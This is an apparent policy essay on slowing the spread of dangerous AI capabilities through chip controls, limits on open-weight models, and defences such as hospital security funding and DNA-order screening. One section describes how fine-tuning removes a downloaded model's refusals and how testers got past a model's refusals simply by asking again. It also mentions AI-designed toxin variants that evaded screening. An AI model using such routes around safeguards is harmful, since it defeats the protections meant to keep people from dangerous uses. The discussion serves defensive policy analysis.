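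Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them without permission. Information security means protecting model weights and research secrets from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to keep out a superpower's spies, and that trying to would drive away the foreign researchers American companies rely on. In their view, public release could be more dangerous than theft by a rival state, and they suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. AI security, the third part of their proposal, consists of safeguards such as refusals, filters and identity checks, backed by legal liability for developers whose models help cause great harm.

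The case for controlling chips depends on computation mattering most. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 96.5% correlation between training computation and capability. This is compatible with Hooker's criticism because the training computation of their models spans about a thousandfold range. When two models differ that much, the one trained with more computation is nearly always more capable, but when they differ by less than a factor of ten, the one trained with less could easily be more capable.

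Chip controls also work much better for restricting the training of models than their use. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, which is hard to hide. But a single eight-chip server can hold GLM-5.3, and Toner doubts that any export rule could keep eight chips out of a basement. The disclosure about Claude makes even training harder to police. backslashN worries that unmonitored computing power may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if it isn't already.

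The United States has tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips. These companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

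China has also proposed controls on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft published in October covers 23 AI technologies, including some models. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source exports, so it probably wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a stricter version could do more than any US measure so far to lengthen the lag between frontier models and open-weight ones.

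Little evidence so far suggests that chip controls lengthen the lag. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but the lag AISI measured in hacking still shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. It might have shrunk more without the controls, but nobody can observe that. The November rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

The best clue to the rule's future effect is a report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its unnamed sources say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. If each new model is five months behind the most advanced models when it comes out, Moonshot's best model would be 5 to 11 months behind with a release every six months, or 8 on average. With a release every year, the average would be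 11 months. The lag for open-weight models as a whole would grow by less if Z.ai or DeepSeek released a model in between, though the rule affects them too.

Developers try to prevent distillation by closing suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. No public study seems to show how much time these measures gain. Mythos Preview offers a rough test, because Anthropic never sold it to the public and Z.ai would have had trouble distilling it. GLM-5.3 still came close to it at hacking within five months. Withholding one model wasn't enough to prevent this, but Z.ai could have learned from other closed models in the meantime, so distillation may still be important.

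### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Fine-tuning can remove a downloaded model's refusals because refusal training changes what the model will say but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Often fine-tuning isn't even necessary. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

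A more promising idea is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing a model's safeguards doesn't make that knowledge available. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

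The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could get around the filter. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a stronger model might work out some of what its developer had removed.

Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, while a recipe for a pathogen depends on particular facts that a developer can delete. Either kind of filtering protects people only if every developer near the frontier does it, since attackers can use the least careful developer's model.

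### The case for openness

AISI warns that releasing a dangerous open-weight model creates a permanent risk, but it also lists benefits of open weights. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to their own work, pay only for the computing, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that openness helps defenders most, because a system that stops one attack can then stop millions, though Papadatos thinks this is overstated.

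In July 2026, as the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the limits. Masnick reports on the blog Techdirt that most of the industry supported the letter, and that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argues that the conditions it wanted would remove most of what makes open models useful. The companies have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to those who host open-weight models, while Anthropic sells only closed models.

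The strongest practical argument against restrictions is that they may gain very little time. If Z.ai had been prevented from releasing GLM-5.3 in late August, the next comparable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have arrived about ten weeks later. That delay would help a browser maker that ships updates every week, but would do almost nothing for a power company that needs years to replace its computers. A restriction would gain more time if it covered every developer near the frontier, which would require China's agreement. Governments might agree more easily to restrict a few extreme capabilities, such as expert virology, than open-weight models in general, and such a narrow agreement would preserve most of the benefits of openness.

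## Preparing defences before a capability spreads

Restrictions on models may delay a capability's spread by only a few weeks or months, so their value depends on how people use that time. A given level of ability gets harder to restrict every year, so Toner thinks that trying to keep it from most people indefinitely would fail and damage freedom.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer to build defences. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security against hacking and plan for recovery from a major attack. To defend against biological weapons, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Many of these measures don't involve AI. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers them as rough ideas.

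The buffer runs from when people can clearly foresee a capability to when it becomes widely available. Limited restrictions lengthen it by delaying wide availability, which is why Toner approves of developers keeping their newest models private for a while. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by helping people foresee the capability sooner, and Toner gives the example of uplift trials in biology. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

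Toner doesn't promise this will work. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't intend the argument to cover AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines smarter than themselves. She suspects many supporters of nonproliferation worry about takeover too and really want a delay of a year or two, which isn't far from her own view.

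### How long defenders are exposed

A simple sum shows whether a buffer is long enough:

exposure = time to write a fix + time to install it − lag

Suppose a frontier model becomes able to break into a common hospital system, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. Engineers start work on the first day and need two months to write a fix, and hospitals need another nine to install it. The hospitals are safe after 11 months, so they are exposed for five. (All the numbers are invented.)

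| | Fix | Installation | Lag | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2 months | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Engineers write the fix twice as fast | 1 month | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Hospitals install it twice as fast | 2 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| The lag doubles | 2 months | 9 months | 12 months | None, with a month to spare |

Doubling the lag helps slightly more than halving the installation time here, but halving the installation time helps more for any hospital that needs over a year to install the fix. A hospital that needs two years is exposed for 20 months. Doubling the lag cuts that to 14 months, and halving the installation time cuts it to eight.

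Averages can hide this problem. Suppose hospitals have four months to install a fix before attackers gain the capability. If 90 hospitals take two months and ten take 22, the average is four months, but those ten are exposed for a year and a half. Speeding up the fast hospitals would not help, because attackers can choose the slow ones.

The formula is too optimistic when a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. A weaker model may then be enough to exploit the flaw.

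Evidence from 2026 suggests that writing fixes is slow too. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to flag 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had confirmed 1,587 of them as serious. It had reported roughly 530 to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were probably only weeks old, so the low share fixed doesn't show that the rest will stay open, but fixes clearly weren't keeping pace with the discovery of flaws.

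Defenders are also slow to fix flaws that attackers already use. The median time to resolve one on the US government's list has risen from 32 days to 43, while the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack has fallen below one day.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying an attack

Installing a fix is only one kind of defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Rules on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

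One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. To avoid the attack, countries could agree to help one another find and prosecute the attackers. To defend against it, grid operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and tell one another about attacks. To remedy the harm, hospitals could keep backup generators and cities could practise restarting the grid.

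When measures act at different stages of an attack, their effects multiply. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, half succeed, and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $500 million. Avoidance prevents 30% of the attacks, defence halves the success rate, and remedy cuts the cost of each success by 40%. The total falls to 70 × 0.25 × $6 million, or $105 million. That is a 79% reduction, though no single measure would have cut the total by more than half. This calculation assumes the measures work independently, but the attackers who aren't deterred by the threat of prison may also be the best at getting past defences.

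Remedies are especially useful for slow organisations. A backup generator keeps a hospital running even when attackers exploit a previously unknown flaw, whereas a patch protects only against the flaw it was written to fix.

Resilience also affects which models are safe to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model can pose an acceptable risk to a society with good defences but an unacceptable one to a society without them. Developers can't release weights only to well-defended countries, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places the model could harm.

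### Resilience or extraordinary government action

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience in reply to Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change employment slowly, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't expect. They quote him as saying that an "abnormal" technology compels the government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

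Kapoor and Narayanan call such action extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Export restrictions that the US Commerce Department imposed in June 2026 seem to meet all three criteria. According to Aspen Digital, the department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

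Their main objection is that such restrictions would have to keep growing. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so governments would eventually need to control open-weight models, paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make all of these controls ineffective. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so it has no single point of failure.

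Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that society has absorbed similar shocks before. When worms spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and improved their updates. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Some of the automatic testing tools, which were free to everyone, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now.

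They acknowledge that their work on slow adoption is not reassuring here. A company has to redesign its work before AI makes it much more productive, but an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out. A hospital that wants to defend itself with AI faces the same delay as the company. The slow adoption that protects jobs therefore gives attackers an advantage, and the case for resilience depends on defenders being able to overcome it.

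Defenders may not be able to fix the weaknesses that some attacks exploit. A browser maker can use the attackers' own tools to find and remove a flaw, but nobody can patch the human immune system. If an engineered virus infected 100 people and cases doubled every five days, it would pass a million cases in about 66 days unless something slowed it. If scientists began developing a vaccine after the first case, it would probably come too late for most of those people. The useful defences would be ones already in place, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and a system for spotting outbreaks.

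Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those steps without controlling AI. That is a good reason to start with those interventions. But if those barriers turn out to be weak, delaying a model's release by a few months could help a lot, so Thompson's position is more convincing for a few biological capabilities than for hacking in general.

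Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions are tempting because a president can act alone to restrict a company, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare warns that if a dangerous open-weight model appears before governments have tests and defences ready, security agencies will easily persuade leaders to impose restrictions. People who want to keep models open therefore have a reason to support spending on defences.

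### Help for hospitals and utilities

The companies that first received Mythos Preview were mostly large American firms with good security teams. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) are more concerned about hospitals, utilities and ports, which often run old systems, can't easily stop work for an update, and can't compete with banks for skilled staff. Many of them have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce, and cheap AI could make those attackers' skills widely available.

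These organisations need more than access to a model. Ee and Kraprayoon propose deciding which defenders need help first, turning models into tools that work in a hospital or water plant, and sending engineers to install them. They compare restrictions without this work to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Many elderly people were still poorly protected when the policy ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

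The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is making a digital copy of a hospital so that engineers can test fixes without endangering patients. The programme addresses the right problem, but its budget is less than $7,000 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals, and it does not cover staff to run the tools.

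The largest commitment comes from a developer, OpenAI, which promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that operators of essential services in the United States will get help first, with other countries to follow. The subsidised access may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion to provide. A utility with no security staff will benefit more from the training than from the model.

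The US government has done more to coordinate cyber defence than to fund it. In July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Aspen Digital welcomes the clearinghouse but says it is unclear how it will help organisations that can't afford to fix the flaws they learn about. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund local utilities, small businesses and open-source software.

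It is too early to say whether any of this has made hospitals safer. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". A useful test would measure how long a sample of hospitals takes to install an important fix, before and after receiving help, with most attention to the slowest tenth.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are a convenient place to guard against biological threats. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from these companies. The companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

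Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace American screening policy to 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

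Under the new policy, suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

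Private buyers are the biggest gap in the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Terrorists are also unlikely to have federal funding. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole market. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) identify other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says an attacker could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use.

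The first of these gaps is growing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report that new techniques make it easier to assemble a genome from short pieces, and that AI agents may get past many current screening methods. They warn that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped. The warning is somewhat more credible because they work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that advocates for screening. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

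By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If, as a simplification, 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time. An attacker who could try five suppliers would have an 81% chance of getting the order filled by at least one (1 − 0.72⁵). If the first refusal led to an arrest, that chance would fall to 28%. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as refusing them.

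Foreign suppliers that want American customers will also have to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that those customers make 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases. The European Union is considering a law that would require screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, though some of its large suppliers say they screen.

AI has already exposed a weakness in DNA screening, which researchers then fixed. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how its scientists used open-source protein-design tools to design thousands of altered versions of a toxin on a computer. Most might have passed the screening systems of the time, although the scientists didn't make any to test whether they worked. Over ten months, they and their partners quietly developed a fix and distributed it to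 DNA suppliers worldwide, then published the work in October 2025.

The episode shows that defenders can move quickly when a few companies control what needs fixing. But it wasn't an adaptation buffer in Toner's sense, because anyone could already download the tools. Secrecy protected the suppliers during those ten months, but would have failed if someone else had noticed the same weakness.

### How the money is divided

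Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for spending on resilience to AI, or a comparable one for frontier safety. The figures that exist cover different things:

| Commitment | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARPA-H's UPGRADE | More than $40 million | Tools for hospital security |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits for using Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | $1 billion | Subsidised model access, training and support |
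| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion over a year | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes |

The last row comes from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which doesn't give a separate sum for resilience. Even a separate sum wouldn't settle the question, because the foundation's resilience work, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes both biosecurity and AI model safety. A grant to test frontier models could count as resilience there and as frontier safety elsewhere. The table does suggest that much of the funding for defence comes from the companies whose models create some of the danger, often in the form of access to those models.

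Spending on adaptation is tracked better for climate change than for AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change rather than preventing it. That share isn't a target for AI, because the right split depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Resilience is useful even if fears about AI prove exaggerated, since hospitals already face ransomware and natural pandemics will keep happening. It protects much less against an AI system that escapes its developer's control, so someone who thinks that danger is likely could reasonably spend most of a budget on frontier safety.

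### Why defenders still need frontier tests

Preparing for cheap models depends on knowing what the most advanced ones can do. In the hospital example, engineers began work on the day the frontier model gained its new ability. If testers had noticed the ability three months late, the hospitals would have been exposed for eight months instead of five. A forecast three months in advance would have reduced the five months to two.

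Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They want developers to test models before release and share the results with governments and outside experts. By 2024, the US defence and health research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already funding work to protect infrastructure because they expected tools that use AI to find flaws to spread.

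Early warnings are hard to judge. Toner warned in 2025 about novices using AI to work with pathogens, but a later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI on the core tasks. She may have been wrong or early. Waiting for certainty would use up the time available to prepare. Governments can limit the harm from false alarms by starting with defences that are worthwhile even if the warning is wrong, such as disease monitoring, and restricting research only if stronger evidence emerges.

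Tests also have to cover models that developers use internally. If a company keeps its strongest model private for a year, outsiders may not learn of a new danger until the model comes out, and by then a competitor may be close to releasing the weights of a similar one. Secrecy delays the spread of a capability, but it can also delay work on defences. Sharing the test results in confidence with the people who write fixes would avoid much of that delay without giving anyone else the model.
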